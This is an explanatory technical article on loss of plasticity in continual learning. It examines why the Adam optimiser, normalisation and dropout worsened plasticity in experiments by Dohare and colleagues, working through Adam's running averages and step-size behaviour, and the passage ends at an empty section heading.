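# Why Adam, normalisation and dropout can speed up loss of plasticity in continual learning

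## What is loss of plasticity, and which standard training tools are in question?

Loss of plasticity is the decline in a neural network's ability to learn new tasks as its training continues. A neural network is a function made of many simple connected units, and each connection has an adjustable number called a weight. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that grows with the network's errors. The weights start small and random, and at that point the network can learn a wide range of tasks. After long training on data that keep changing, the same network may learn the next task slowly or badly, even when that task is no harder than the first.

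Most deep learning avoids loss of plasticity because it takes place in the train-once setting, where developers train a network on one fixed dataset until they are satisfied, then freeze the weights and use it. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) give ChatGPT as an example in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. When a lot of new data arrives, developers usually discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. In continual learning, training continues while the data or the targets change, often as a long sequence of tasks. Non-stationarity means any change over time in the inputs, targets or rewards that a network learns from.

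Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, the preprint of the same work, illustrate the difference with a robot navigating a house whose owners rearrange the rooms every month. A train-once robot needs retraining from scratch each time, while a continual learner keeps learning from its sensor data. The robot shows catastrophic forgetting if the owners restore an old layout and it can no longer handle it, because new learning has overwritten the old. It shows loss of plasticity if it learns its fiftieth layout much less well than a factory-new robot would. Researchers have studied forgetting far more than loss of plasticity.

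The tools in question are the Adam optimiser, normalisation and dropout. All three became standard because they help when a network is trained only once. In experiments by Dohare and colleagues, they made loss of plasticity worse, although there were decent reasons to expect them to reduce it.

### How researchers measure the loss

The ability to learn includes trainability, which is the ability to fit new training data, and generalisability, which is the ability to do well on unseen data after fitting. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) gives an example of losing each. Some networks can no longer lower the training loss after a sequence of unrelated tasks. Others are warm-started, meaning they train first on part of a dataset and then on all of it, and they end up doing worse on unseen data than networks trained on the whole dataset from the start.

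*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that the literature often confuses trainability with generalisability. A network whose updates no longer have any effect cannot adapt at all, but one that still fits its training data may fail to improve on new data. Researchers test generalisability on held-out examples, as *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) does with the test splits of its benchmarks. For trainability, *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) uses two tests, one that shuffles the pixels of the images at each new task and one that shuffles the labels. The choice of test matters because some of the standard tools exist mainly to improve generalisability.

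The simplest way to detect loss of plasticity is to train a network on a long series of equally hard tasks and watch its accuracy. Dohare and colleagues built such a series from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats from houses or stop signs from school buses. The network trained on 1,200 images per task and then classified 200 others. Because the average difficulty stays the same, a lasting fall in accuracy has to come from the network. With ordinary training, networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

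That method fails when the tasks themselves get harder. In a second experiment the same team gave a network five classes of images, then ten, and so on up to 100. Accuracy would fall in any case as the choices multiplied, so they compared the network at each stage with one retrained from scratch on the same classes. The continuing network was ahead at first and finished 5% behind. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn this comparison into a general definition. In simplified form:

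loss of plasticity at task T = L(continuing network) − L(fresh network)

Here L is the loss on task T after each network has trained on T with the same optimiser. A positive value means that the network's history has harmed it.

The two measures can give different results. In many runs, accuracy rises over the first tasks and then falls, so for a while a network can learn worse than it did earlier but still better than a fresh one.

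### Three quantities that change as plasticity falls

The basic training rule is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. At each step t the backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient gₜ, the direction in weight space in which the loss on the current example or small batch rises fastest. SGD then moves the weights θ the other way, scaled by a step size α (also called the learning rate):

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α·gₜ

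The weights are the only part of this rule that differs between the first task and the thousandth. Dohare and colleagues therefore conclude that the random starting weights must have some useful properties that training gradually removes. They track three quantities that change as plasticity falls.

The first is weight size, which they measure as the average absolute value of the weights. It grows steadily under plain SGD. Large weights tend to go with slow learning, partly because they lower the effective learning rate, which is the size of an update relative to the size of the weights it changes. An update of length 0.01 changes a weight vector of length 1 by 1%, but a vector of length 10 by only 0.1%.

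Another is the share of dead units. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. A dead unit outputs zero on every input, so no gradient flows through it and its incoming weights stop changing. The team checked each unit on 2,000 sample images at the start of every task. In Online Permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the pixels of a set of handwritten digits in a new way, up to 25% of units had died after 800 tasks at one step size.

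Effective rank, the last of the three, measures how many independent directions a layer's activations use. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), define it for any matrix. For a network layer, take the matrix with one row per example and one column per unit, and compute its singular values σ₁, …, σ_q, which give the strength of the activations along each independent direction. Divide each by their sum to get shares pₖ. Then

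effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

With two singular values of 5 and 5, the shares are 0.5 and 0.5 and the effective rank is 2. With 9 and 1, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the effective rank is about 1.38, although the ordinary rank is still 2. A low effective rank means that many units carry nearly redundant information. This may do no harm on the current task, but it makes a poor starting point for the next. In some experiments, Dohare and colleagues use a cruder related measure, the stable rank, which is how many singular values, counted from the largest, must be added to exceed 99% of the total.

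These measures are correlates of plasticity loss, and treating them as more than that is risky. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) proves by counterexample that some widely used diagnostics fail to predict whether a network has lost trainability on a given task. Fewer dead units or a higher rank may suggest that a tool preserves plasticity, but only performance on new tasks can show whether it does.

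Several methods act on these quantities directly. L2 regularisation adds a penalty to the loss based on the squared size of the weights, which pulls them towards zero at every step. Shrink and perturb shrinks all the weights slightly and adds small random noise to them. Continual backpropagation is gradient descent that also keeps reinitialising a very small share of the least-used units. In one experiment, it reinitialised about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates.

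### Adam

SGD applies the same step size to every weight. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, adjusts the step for each weight separately by keeping two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

mₜ = β1·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β1)·gₜ

vₜ = β2·vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β2)·gₜ²

The second average, v, is the second-moment estimate. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first, which Adam corrects by dividing each by a factor that approaches 1 as t grows (β1ᵗ is β1 to the power t):

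m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β1ᵗ)

v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β2ᵗ)

The weights then move by the ratio of the two:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α·m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Adam's default settings are α = 0.001, β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The decay rates β1 and β2 set how many recent gradients each average covers, roughly 10 for 0.9 and 1,000 for 0.999. Standard Adam means Adam with these default decay rates. Tuned Adam sets both to 0.99, so each average covers about 100 steps.

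At Adam's first step with the default decay rates, m₁ is 0.1·g and v₁ is 0.001·g². Without bias correction, the weight would move by about 3.2α. With correction, m̂₁ is g and v̂₁ is g², so the weight moves by almost exactly α, whatever the size of the gradient.

Adam's steps barely depend on the scale of the gradients, which is much of its appeal in a single training run. Multiplying every gradient by 100 hardly changes the steps, so one setting of α works for many networks with little tuning. Steps also shrink automatically near a good solution, where successive gradients tend to point in different directions and cancel in m but not in v.

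Kingma and Ba list among Adam's advantages that it "does not require a stationary objective", and Adam later did well in reinforcement learning, where the objective keeps changing. However, their derivation of the bias correction requires either that the typical squared gradient stays constant or that the decay rate gives little weight to gradients from too far back. Whether a memory of 1,000 steps is short enough depends on how quickly the gradients change.

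### Normalisation and dropout

A normalisation layer rescales the signals inside a network to a fixed mean and variance. From each value x it subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ,

x̂ = (x − μ) / σ

and usually then applies a learned scale and shift, so that the network can still represent whatever it could before. The versions differ in what μ and σ average over.

Batch normalisation (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015, *Batch Normalization*) averages each unit's values over the examples in the current mini-batch. Layer normalisation (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016, *Layer Normalization*) averages over all the units in a layer for each example, so it works even when examples arrive one at a time. Online normalisation (Chiley, Sharapov and colleagues, 2019, *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks*) treats each unit separately, as batch normalisation does, but uses running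 averages over past examples instead of a mini-batch. It reached 76.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.4% for batch normalisation. Dohare and colleagues chose online normalisation for their comparison because Online Permuted MNIST presents its images one at a time.

When a network is trained only once, normalisation mainly speeds up training. It keeps signals in a range where gradients flow well, which allows larger learning rates. Ioffe and Szegedy used it to match the accuracy of an existing image classifier with 14 times fewer training steps. Normalisation also seemed likely to protect against dead units, because a unit whose input has a mean of zero and a variance of one should be positive on some examples and so stay alive. Dohare and colleagues also expected a higher effective rank, because earlier work had found that batch normalisation makes a network's weight matrices better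 conditioned, meaning that their largest and smallest singular values are closer together.

As a side effect, normalisation can gradually lower the effective learning rate. Doubling all the weights that feed a normalised layer leaves its output unchanged, so the loss does not penalise large weights. Chiley and colleagues explain that steps of a fixed size then make the weights grow, so each further step has less effect. Ba and colleagues regard this as an advantage in a single run, where it acts as a kind of automatic early stopping and steadies convergence.

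Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced the original form, in which each hidden unit is dropped with probability 0.5 every time a training example is presented. Each presentation therefore trains a different "thinned" network, a term from *Dropout* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2014). At test time all the units are active, with their outgoing weights halved to compensate, and the full network approximates the average of these thinned networks.

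Dropout is meant to prevent overfitting, which is doing well on the training data and poorly on anything else. A unit cannot depend on particular other units that may be missing next time, so it has to learn something useful by itself. On ordinary MNIST, Hinton and colleagues cut the number of test errors from 160, the best published result for a standard network of that kind, to about 130, and to about 110 when they also dropped some input pixels. Units that do not depend on one another should also carry more varied information, so Dohare and colleagues expected dropout to raise the effective rank and perhaps reduce loss of plasticity.

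### Why reinforcement learning never stands still

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Its training data change even when its environment does not, partly because its own behaviour changes. A simulated ant-like robot that keeps jumping too high early in training collects data about jumping, but once it can walk, it collects data about quite different positions and movements. The training targets also change. Many agents learn a value V(s), the total future reward they can expect from a situation s, by moving it towards r + γ·V(s′), where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation and γ is a discount on later rewards. Since V(s′) is itself an output of the network, each update changes the targets for later ones. Klein and colleagues point out that significant plasticity loss can therefore occur in an entirely stationary environment. Proximal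 policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with applications from robotics to training language models on human feedback, and practitioners normally run it with Adam.

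## What did the experiments that compared these tools find?

Dohare and colleagues (preprint 2023; final article in *Nature*, August 2024) compared Adam, normalisation and dropout side by side in only one experiment, Online Permuted MNIST. After 800 tasks, networks trained with any one of the three were less accurate than networks trained with plain SGD. A small regression problem adds some evidence about Adam. Two larger experiments with photographs show that standard networks lose plasticity, but they cannot show which tool is responsible.

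### The set-up of Online Permuted MNIST

MNIST contains 60,000 greyscale training images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. For every task, the team drew a random reordering of the 784 pixel positions and applied it to all the images, leaving the labels unchanged. A network without convolutional layers has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so every ordering is equally hard for it. There are about 10¹⁹³⁰ possible orderings, far more than any experiment could use.

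The network had three hidden layers of 2,000 ReLU units and ten outputs, one for each digit. It trained on each image once per task and updated its weights after every image, for a total of 60,000 updates per task and 48 million over the whole run. The network received no signal when a new task began.

The score for each task was the percentage of its 60,000 images that the network classified correctly as they arrived. Slow learning lowers this score because early mistakes count as much as late ones. Each image appears only once per task, so memorising individual images does not raise the score. A network reset before every task would keep scoring at the level of the first task, so the first point on the curve is also the baseline for comparing later tasks with a fresh network.

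With plain SGD, accuracy rose over the early tasks and then fell steadily. Before testing any remedies, Dohare and colleagues checked how general this decline was, starting with several step sizes. In runs of 150 tasks, they also varied the width of the layers from 100 to 10,000 units. Narrow networks lost the most plasticity, but even the widest lost some. When they changed the pixel order after every 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million images, accuracy declined across tasks even at the slowest rate of change. Plain SGD then served as the baseline for judging whether each tool slowed or hastened the decline.

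Others have since reproduced the baseline result. *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that test accuracy also fell consistently in a network of the same shape trained on permuted MNIST. This confirms the underlying problem but not the ranking of the tools.

### Adam, normalisation and dropout against plain SGD

The team separately tested Adam, normalisation, dropout and three methods for preserving plasticity. The results below compare each method with plain SGD unless they describe a trend.

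| Method | Accuracy | Dead units | Weight size | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | falls steeply, ends lower | rise early, level off near 60% | similar | large early drop |
| Online normalisation | higher early, lower later | fewer early, more later | keeps growing | higher early, lower later |
| Dropout (probability 0.1) | lower | similar | similar | similar |
| L2 regularisation | still falls, ends higher | keep increasing | stops growing | lower |
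| Shrink and perturb | almost no decline, ends higher | fewer | stops growing | lower |
| Continual backpropagation | no decline | almost none | stops growing | stays high |

Adam did by far the most damage, and Dohare and colleagues call its loss of plasticity catastrophic. Most of the internal damage came early in training. If 60% of the 6,000 hidden units are dead, about 2,400 still work, which would probably be enough for MNIST if they carried varied information. The early collapse in effective rank suggests they did not. Average weight size was about the same as with plain SGD, so larger weights cannot explain why Adam did so much worse. A more likely cause is that Adam's two running averages respond to change at different speeds.

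Elsayed and Mahmood also found in 2023 that Adam loses plasticity on MNIST with permuted inputs. On later tasks, it did much worse than Adam with restarts. Mahmood co-wrote both studies, so the evidence is not fully independent. This comparison was also between Adam with and without restarts, so it doesn't show whether SGD would have done better.

Online normalisation helped at first. The network was more accurate than one trained with plain SGD, and it had fewer dead units and a higher effective rank. In the preprint, Dohare and colleagues note that dead units began to appear after around 200 tasks, or about 12 million images. By the later tasks, the normalised network had more dead units than the plain one, a lower effective rank and lower accuracy. Changing the settings of online normalisation moved the peak in accuracy earlier or later, but accuracy still fell afterwards. An experiment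 that stopped after a few dozen tasks would probably have made normalisation look useful for continual learning.

Dropout gave no such early benefit. Accuracy was worse, and a higher dropout probability made it fall sooner and more sharply. Dead units, weight size and effective rank were all about the same as with plain SGD, so none of these three correlates explains the extra loss. The team left the cause for future work.

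The other methods in the table also fit the correlates poorly. L2 regularisation and shrink and perturb both produced a lower effective rank than plain SGD but ended with higher accuracy. All the methods that preserved plasticity stopped the weights from growing, which supports the team's view that small weights matter, but weight size does not distinguish Adam or dropout from plain SGD. The accuracy curves are therefore much better evidence about these tools than the internal measurements.

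### Adam on a problem that changes slowly

The team also tested Adam on Slowly-Changing Regression, a problem so small that one run takes 15 minutes on a single processor core. It differs from permuted MNIST in almost every respect. The network predicts a number instead of a class, and the data change gradually instead of abruptly.

Each input has 22 bits. Six are random for every example, and one is always 1. The other 15 stay fixed for 10,000 examples at a time, after which one of them, chosen at random, flips. A run has 3 million examples, so this happens about 300 times.

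A second, fixed network produces the correct answers. It has 100 hidden units with weights of +1 or −1. Each unit switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 22 × 0.7 − S, where S is the number of its negative weights. This is equivalent to requiring that at least 16 of the 22 input bits match the unit's weights. A bit matches if it is 1 where the weight is positive or 0 where the weight is negative.

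The learning network has only five hidden units, so it cannot reproduce the whole function. It can at best approximate the function for the current values of the slow bits, and it has to revise that approximation as they flip. The flips change only the inputs, not the function.

Dohare and colleagues ran this problem with six activation functions, the rules that turn a unit's input into its output: sigmoid, tanh, ELU, leaky ReLU, ReLU and Swish. They made 100 runs for each combination of activation function and step size. With SGD, the error started low and then rose in every case. It reached the level of a linear model with ReLU and tanh, but rose less with ELU.

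Replacing SGD with Adam usually, though not necessarily always, made the loss of plasticity worse. The poor result on permuted MNIST is therefore not just due to ReLU units, classification or sudden task changes. However, the network had only five hidden units, far fewer than networks in practical use. The team reports this comparison only for Adam, so the evidence against normalisation and dropout comes from permuted MNIST alone.

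### What the ImageNet and CIFAR-100 experiments can show

Accuracy on Continual ImageNet, the long series of two-class photograph tasks, had fallen to 77% by the 2,000th task, according to the preprint. The network had three convolutional and three fully connected layers. It trained on each task for 250 passes through the images in batches of 100, a total of 3,000 updates.

The optimiser was SGD with momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to plain SGD but, unlike Adam, does not divide by their size. The published curves include no runs with Adam, normalisation or dropout. They show that a conventional network can lose plasticity without them, so these tools can at most worsen a problem that has another root cause.

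Unlike in permuted MNIST, the team reset the weights leading into the output units to zero at the start of each ImageNet task. This gave the network some help at each change of task, but it still lost plasticity. L2 regularisation was enough to keep accuracy improving over at least 5,000 tasks.

The experiment with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, is easier to misread because its network did include batch normalisation. Dohare and colleagues used an 18-layer residual network, which has extra connections that skip over layers. They trained it with the usual recipe for such networks: SGD with momentum, batch normalisation, L2 regularisation, random changes to the training images and a learning rate that fell from 0.1 to 0.0008. They reset the learning rate to 0.1 whenever five new classes arrived, and trained for 200 passes through the data in each of the 20 stages. To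 limit overfitting, they started each new stage from the weights that had done best on separate validation images in the stage before.

The continuing network stayed ahead of a retrained one up to about 40 classes but ended 5% behind. Both networks used batch normalisation, so the gap measures how a long training history affects the whole training setup. To isolate the contribution of batch normalisation, the team would have had to run both networks without it and see whether the gap shrank.

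One result suggests that batch normalisation can be part of a network that keeps its plasticity. When Dohare and colleagues added continual backpropagation to the same recipe, the 5% gap disappeared, and the network reached 76.13% accuracy on all 100 classes. They describe that gap as about the size of the drop from removing a notable advance such as batch normalisation, so a developer who removed batch normalisation to protect plasticity could lose as much accuracy as they hoped to keep. The recipe also included L2 regularisation, which did not prevent the loss of plasticity, although it had been enough on Continual ImageNet.

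### How much the result depends on tuning

For Online Permuted MNIST, the team tried a range of settings for each method, with ten runs per setting. They normally chose the setting with the highest average accuracy over all 800 tasks and ran it 20 more times, so the final curves average 30 runs. This procedure is reasonable, but their choices for each tool affect how the comparison should be interpreted.

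The researchers tuned Adam's step size and left β1 and β2 at their defaults. Other step sizes changed how quickly accuracy dropped but did not prevent the drop. The article also says that all the algorithms used a step size of 0.003, which conflicts with its account of the tuning, but the preprint describes Adam runs with different step sizes, so the tuning probably took place.

Adam's decay rates could matter more. In the same article's reinforcement learning experiments, the team set both rates to 0.99 and found that PPO lost much less plasticity. They describe standard Adam's failure in those experiments as similar to its failure on permuted MNIST, but they do not report testing Adam with tuned decay rates on permuted MNIST. The permuted MNIST finding is therefore about standard Adam, and it is unclear how much of the damage would remain with better decay rates.

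Their choice does reflect common practice. *Learning to Forget* (2026), a more recent study of learning from a stream of images whose labels change, tries five step sizes for Adam but leaves its other settings at the defaults in PyTorch, a standard deep learning library. Many people who use Adam in continual learning will be using the version that did so badly.

For dropout, the team departed from their usual rule and plotted a probability of 0.1 instead of the best one in the sweep, 0.03. They reasoned that 0.1 is closer to what people use and that 0.03 is barely dropout at all. Accuracy at 0.03 was almost identical to accuracy with plain SGD. (The main text of the preprint gives 0.01 as the best value, but its appendix and the final article both give 0.03.)

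I would not call this unfair, but it changes how to read the curve.

With the usual rule, the dropout curve would have nearly matched the baseline. In the sweep, ordinary amounts of dropout hurt performance on this problem, very small amounts made no difference, and no amount helped. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* reports a similarly small tuned dropout probability, 0.01, for permuted MNIST with SGD at a step size of 0.003.

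The test of normalisation has the most gaps. It covers only online normalisation. Batch and layer normalisation are much more common and might behave differently over 800 tasks. The preprint's plots of different settings for online normalisation also average only three runs each, compared with ten for the other methods.

The team used a step size of 0.003 because it was the best value for plain SGD. Normalisation allows larger steps, so a normalised network may have a different best value. A different step size might have delayed the decline or brought it forward.

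Updating after every image also affects the other tools. The gradient from one image is much noisier than the average over a batch of 100, and Adam's step depends on both the average gradient and its variability. We cannot tell from this comparison whether the gap between Adam and SGD would be as large with batches, which most deep learning uses.

Practitioners also rarely use these tools alone. A typical setup might combine Adam with a normalisation layer and some form of L2 regularisation. L2 regularisation reduced the loss of plasticity when added to plain SGD, so it might offset some of the harm from Adam or normalisation. The permuted MNIST comparison did not include such combinations.

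Finally, the three-way comparison rests on a single benchmark, which reorders all the pixels 800 times. This makes consecutive tasks largely independent, so what a network has learned about one ordering is of little use for the next. Dohare and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it isolates plasticity from the benefits of earlier learning, but few real data streams change so completely or so many times.

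### Do train-once tools fail to transfer?

In the preprint, Dohare and colleagues write that some of the most successful tools for training a network once "do not transfer well to continual learning", and that researchers should develop tools for continual learning directly.

L2 regularisation was an exception. It is also a standard tool for networks that are trained once, and the team included it, like Adam, normalisation and dropout, because it is common in practice. It reduced the loss of plasticity, although only within a small range of settings. So the fact that a tool comes from the train-once setting isn't enough to tell whether it will help or harm continual learning. The experiments do show that a tool's success in a single training run is poor evidence that it will work in long continual training.

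The evidence against standard Adam is good, because the effect was large and usually appeared on a second, very different problem. Later researchers have designed experiments around this effect. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* used Adam as a "stress test", on the reasoning that an activation function that preserves plasticity with Adam has passed a harder trial. The choice also drew on other work that linked Adam to loss of plasticity.

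The experiments show only that online normalisation eventually did harm on one benchmark, and that dropout did harm there at ordinary probabilities. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (2025) more cautiously describes train-once techniques in general as "often unsuccessful in continual learning". That wording allows that L2 regularisation may work, as may versions of the other tools that the experiments did not test.

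## Why can Adam lose plasticity faster than plain gradient descent?

Adam sets each step by dividing a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. When gradients suddenly change size, the first average adjusts within a few dozen updates, but the second can take thousands. Until it catches up, Adam's steps can be several times too large or far too small. Steps that are too large can disable units, which would help explain why Adam did so much worse than plain SGD on Online Permuted MNIST. This mismatch can't fully explain loss of plasticity, because SGD doesn't use these averages and also loses plasticity.

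### When the gradient suddenly grows

Suppose the gradient for one weight has been 0.01 for a long time. Adam's average gradient m is 0.01 and its second-moment estimate v is 0.0001, so √v is also 0.01. The ratio m/√v is 1, so the weight moves by the step size α at every update. Bias correction no longer has an effect this late in training, and ε is too small to matter.

Then the task changes and the gradient jumps to 1. With the default β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, the next update gives

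m = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109

v = 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.0011

The square root of v is about 0.033. It has grown by a factor of only 3.3, while m has grown by a factor of 10.9, so the weight moves by α × 0.109/0.033, or about 3.3α.

The steps keep growing for a while because m rises faster than √v. After k updates on the new task,

m = 1 − 0.99 × 0.9ᵏ

v = 1 − 0.9999 × 0.999ᵏ

The step peaks at about 6.6α after 12 updates, when m is 0.72 and √v is 0.11. It then shrinks slowly as v continues to grow.

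With tuned Adam, where both decay rates are 0.99, the first update after the change gives m = 0.0199 and v ≈ 0.0101. The step is only about 0.2α and gradually returns to α. The table gives step lengths as multiples of α, and its last column shows the reverse case, where the gradient falls from 1 to 0.01.

| Updates since the change | Rise, standard Adam | Rise, tuned Adam | Fall, standard Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
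| 1 | 3.3 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.016 |
| 9,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

Over the first 100 updates after the rise, the weight moves about 466α with standard Adam and 60α with tuned Adam. With a tenfold rise instead of a hundredfold one, the peak is still 5.2α.

Real gradients are noisier than this. If the gradient keeps the same size but changes sign at random, positive and negative values mostly cancel in m, and a typical step of standard Adam is about 0.23α. After the gradient's size jumps a hundredfold, the first step is typically about 3α, or 13 times the usual length. With tuned Adam, that first step is only about 40% longer than usual.

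SGD's step is proportional to the gradient, so it would grow 100 times in the same example. But a gradient of a given size produces the same SGD step at any point in training, so if α is small enough for the large gradients at the start, it should also be small enough for equally large ones at a task change. Adam's first step has length α because of bias correction, but its steps at a later task change can be several times longer. A value of α that was safe at the start may then no longer be safe.

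### Why equal decay rates limit the step

When β1 and β2 have the same value β, both averages give the gradient from j updates ago the same weight, wⱼ = (1 − β)βʲ. These weights add up to 1. That makes m a weighted mean of past gradients and v the same weighted mean of their squares. The difference between v and m² is

v − m² = Σ wⱼ(gⱼ − m)²

Expanding the right-hand side confirms this, because it gives v − 2m² + m², which is v − m². Each term in the sum is a square multiplied by a positive weight, so the sum cannot be negative. Therefore m² ≤ v, so |m| ≤ √v and no step can exceed α, whatever the gradients are.

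Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*, prove that v is at least m² for every sequence of gradients only if the two rates are equal. Standard Adam still has a limit, but a higher one. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the two sets of weights gives

longest possible step = α(1 − β1) / √((1 − β2)(1 − β1²/β2))

as long as β1² is smaller than β2. For the default rates this is about 7.3α, so the peak of 6.6α in the example is close to the worst case. For 0.9 and 0.95, a pair that Zhou and colleagues say is increasingly common in large-scale training, it is only about 1.16α. The rates therefore do not have to be exactly equal to prevent very long steps.

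With equal rates, a surprising gradient shortens the step. Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, show this by rewriting v as

v = m² + β × (running average of (previous m − g)²)

The second term measures how far recent gradients differ from their running mean. The authors prove that Adam's update has this form only if β1 = β2. In the example with tuned Adam, the first gradient of the new task was 1 when the running mean was 0.01. This difference contributes about 0.0097 to the new v, while m² contributes only 0.0004, so the step shrinks to 0.2α. With the default decay rates, the same difference makes the step longer.

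A mismatch between Adam's two memory lengths also affects its steps when gradients change gradually. *Why β1 = β2 Is Dynamically Special in Adam* (2026) identifies an error in the update proportional to the difference between these lengths times the rate at which the logarithm of the gradient's size changes. The error disappears only when β1 = β2. In standard Adam, the memory lengths differ by about 990 updates. If a gradient grows by 0.01% per update, the steps are roughly 10% too long, which is a much milder effect than that of a sudden change.

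None of this proves that equal rates preserve plasticity. Zhou and colleagues tested Adam with equal rates mostly on language models of up to 1 billion parameters. They found that a rescaled version of (v − m²)/m² had nearly the same distribution early, midway and late in training. They did not measure plasticity or claim that equal rates always work better than the standard settings.

### When the gradient suddenly shrinks

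If the gradient falls from 1 to 0.01, v starts near 1 and falls by at most 0.1% per update. After 100 updates, m has settled at 0.01 but √v is still 0.95, so the weight moves by about 0.01α. Over the first 1,000 updates, the new gradient moves the weight by only about 13α, compared with 1,000α if v had adjusted at once. The step reaches a tenth of α after about 4,600 updates, and after 9,000, v is still about twice its correct value. A task in Online Permuted MNIST lasts 60,000 updates, so the delay would take up about 15% of it. A task of 3,000 updates, as in Continual ImageNet, would end long before v had adjusted.

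Both errors can occur within one task. The loss jumps when the task changes, so gradients rise and Adam's steps become too long. As the network learns, gradients shrink again but v stays too high, which makes the steps too short. SGD's steps also shrink when gradients do, so short steps could explain why Adam loses its usual advantage over SGD, but long steps are a more likely reason for it to do worse.

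Tuned Adam recovers from a fall in gradient size about ten times sooner than standard Adam, after roughly 900 updates. But it averages gradients over about 100 updates instead of 10, so it follows the old gradient for longer. In this example, the old gradient remaining in m moves the weight about another 200α in the old direction, compared with about 9α for standard Adam. Setting both rates to 0.9 reduces this to about 18α and still limits each step to α. The example exaggerates the problem, because gradients at the end of a task are usually small and noisy, but it shows that the effect of equal rates can depend heavily on their value.

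### How long steps can disable units

If a ReLU unit has 100 inputs that all equal 1 and α is 0.001, an update that lowers every incoming weight by α reduces the unit's total input by 0.1, and one that lowers them by 6.6α reduces it by 0.66. Over the 100 updates after the task change, the drop could reach 46.6 with standard Adam and 6 with tuned Adam. Both totals assume that the gradient keeps its sign and size, which it rarely would for so long because the loss changes as the weights move.

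An overshoot can kill a ReLU unit, which then receives no gradient to correct it. Adam keeps moving the unit's incoming weights after this happens, because its average gradient shrinks by only 10% per update while v hardly changes. In total, the weights move a further distance of about nine times the last step, which takes the unit further from recovery. It can revive only if its inputs change, for example because an earlier layer changes or a new task brings different images.

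Sigmoid and tanh units can saturate rather than die in this way. When their total input is far from zero, their output curve is nearly flat and their gradient is close to zero. Adam can compensate for small gradients because it divides by √v, but only after v has fallen, which takes thousands of updates at the default setting.

*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* cites a 2021 suggestion by Dohare and colleagues that Adam can also struggle to change large weights. When Adam's steps have a length of about α, a weight of 5 needs about 5,000 updates to reach zero at α = 0.001, however large its gradient is. Equal decay rates would not help, because they limit every step to α.

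### What stabilised Adam in a test with changing labels

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, created conditions that should produce very long steps. They gave 5,000 MNIST images random labels and trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to memorise the labels. After a fixed number of updates, they drew new random labels for the same images and continued training from the current weights. Once a network has memorised its data, its loss is near zero and its gradients are very small, and new labels raise both at once.

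With standard Adam and a step size of 0.001, training soon diverged. Most of the ReLU units stopped responding, and accuracy fell to a trivial level on a task that a fresh network could solve perfectly. Lyle and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between Adam's two averages, which makes Adam divide a large number by a much smaller one just after a task change.

They restored stability by changing two settings. First, they lowered β2 from 0.999 to 0.9. They describe this as making the second-moment estimate update faster, but since β1 was also 0.9, it made the two rates equal and capped the steps at α. Second, they added a constant of 0.001 to v before taking the square root. This works like a larger ε:

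step = α·m̂ / (√(v̂ + 0.001) + ε)

The extra constant matters most for weights with small gradients. If a gradient jumps from 0.0001 to 0.01, the step in standard Adam again peaks at 6.6α, because the peak depends only on the ratio of the two gradients. With the constant added, the square root cannot fall below about 0.032, so the step never exceeds about 0.32α, even if β2 stays at 0.999. For gradients well below 0.03, the denominator is almost fixed and Adam behaves much like SGD with momentum. This protects against large steps, but Adam also stops enlarging the steps of weights with small gradients.

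In the earlier example, where the gradient rises to 1, the constant lowers the peak only from 6.6α to about 6.3α. How much ε protects a network therefore depends on the size of its gradients. Lyle and colleagues note that DQN, an influential reinforcement learning algorithm for playing Atari games, uses a much larger ε than the default in optimisation libraries. They suggest that researchers had been choosing more stable settings without meaning to.

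This is good evidence that the default settings caused the collapse, since the network and the data stayed the same. But the team changed β2 and the constant together, so the test does not establish whether either change alone would have been enough. The test also compared two versions of Adam with each other, rather than Adam with SGD. Having memorised labels suddenly become meaningless is also close to a worst case for the optimiser.

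This explanation has limits. Lyle and colleagues also found that resetting only the optimiser's state did not improve plasticity in a set of small reinforcement learning problems. A reset should have helped if out-of-date averages had been the main problem there.

### When SGD should track a moving target better

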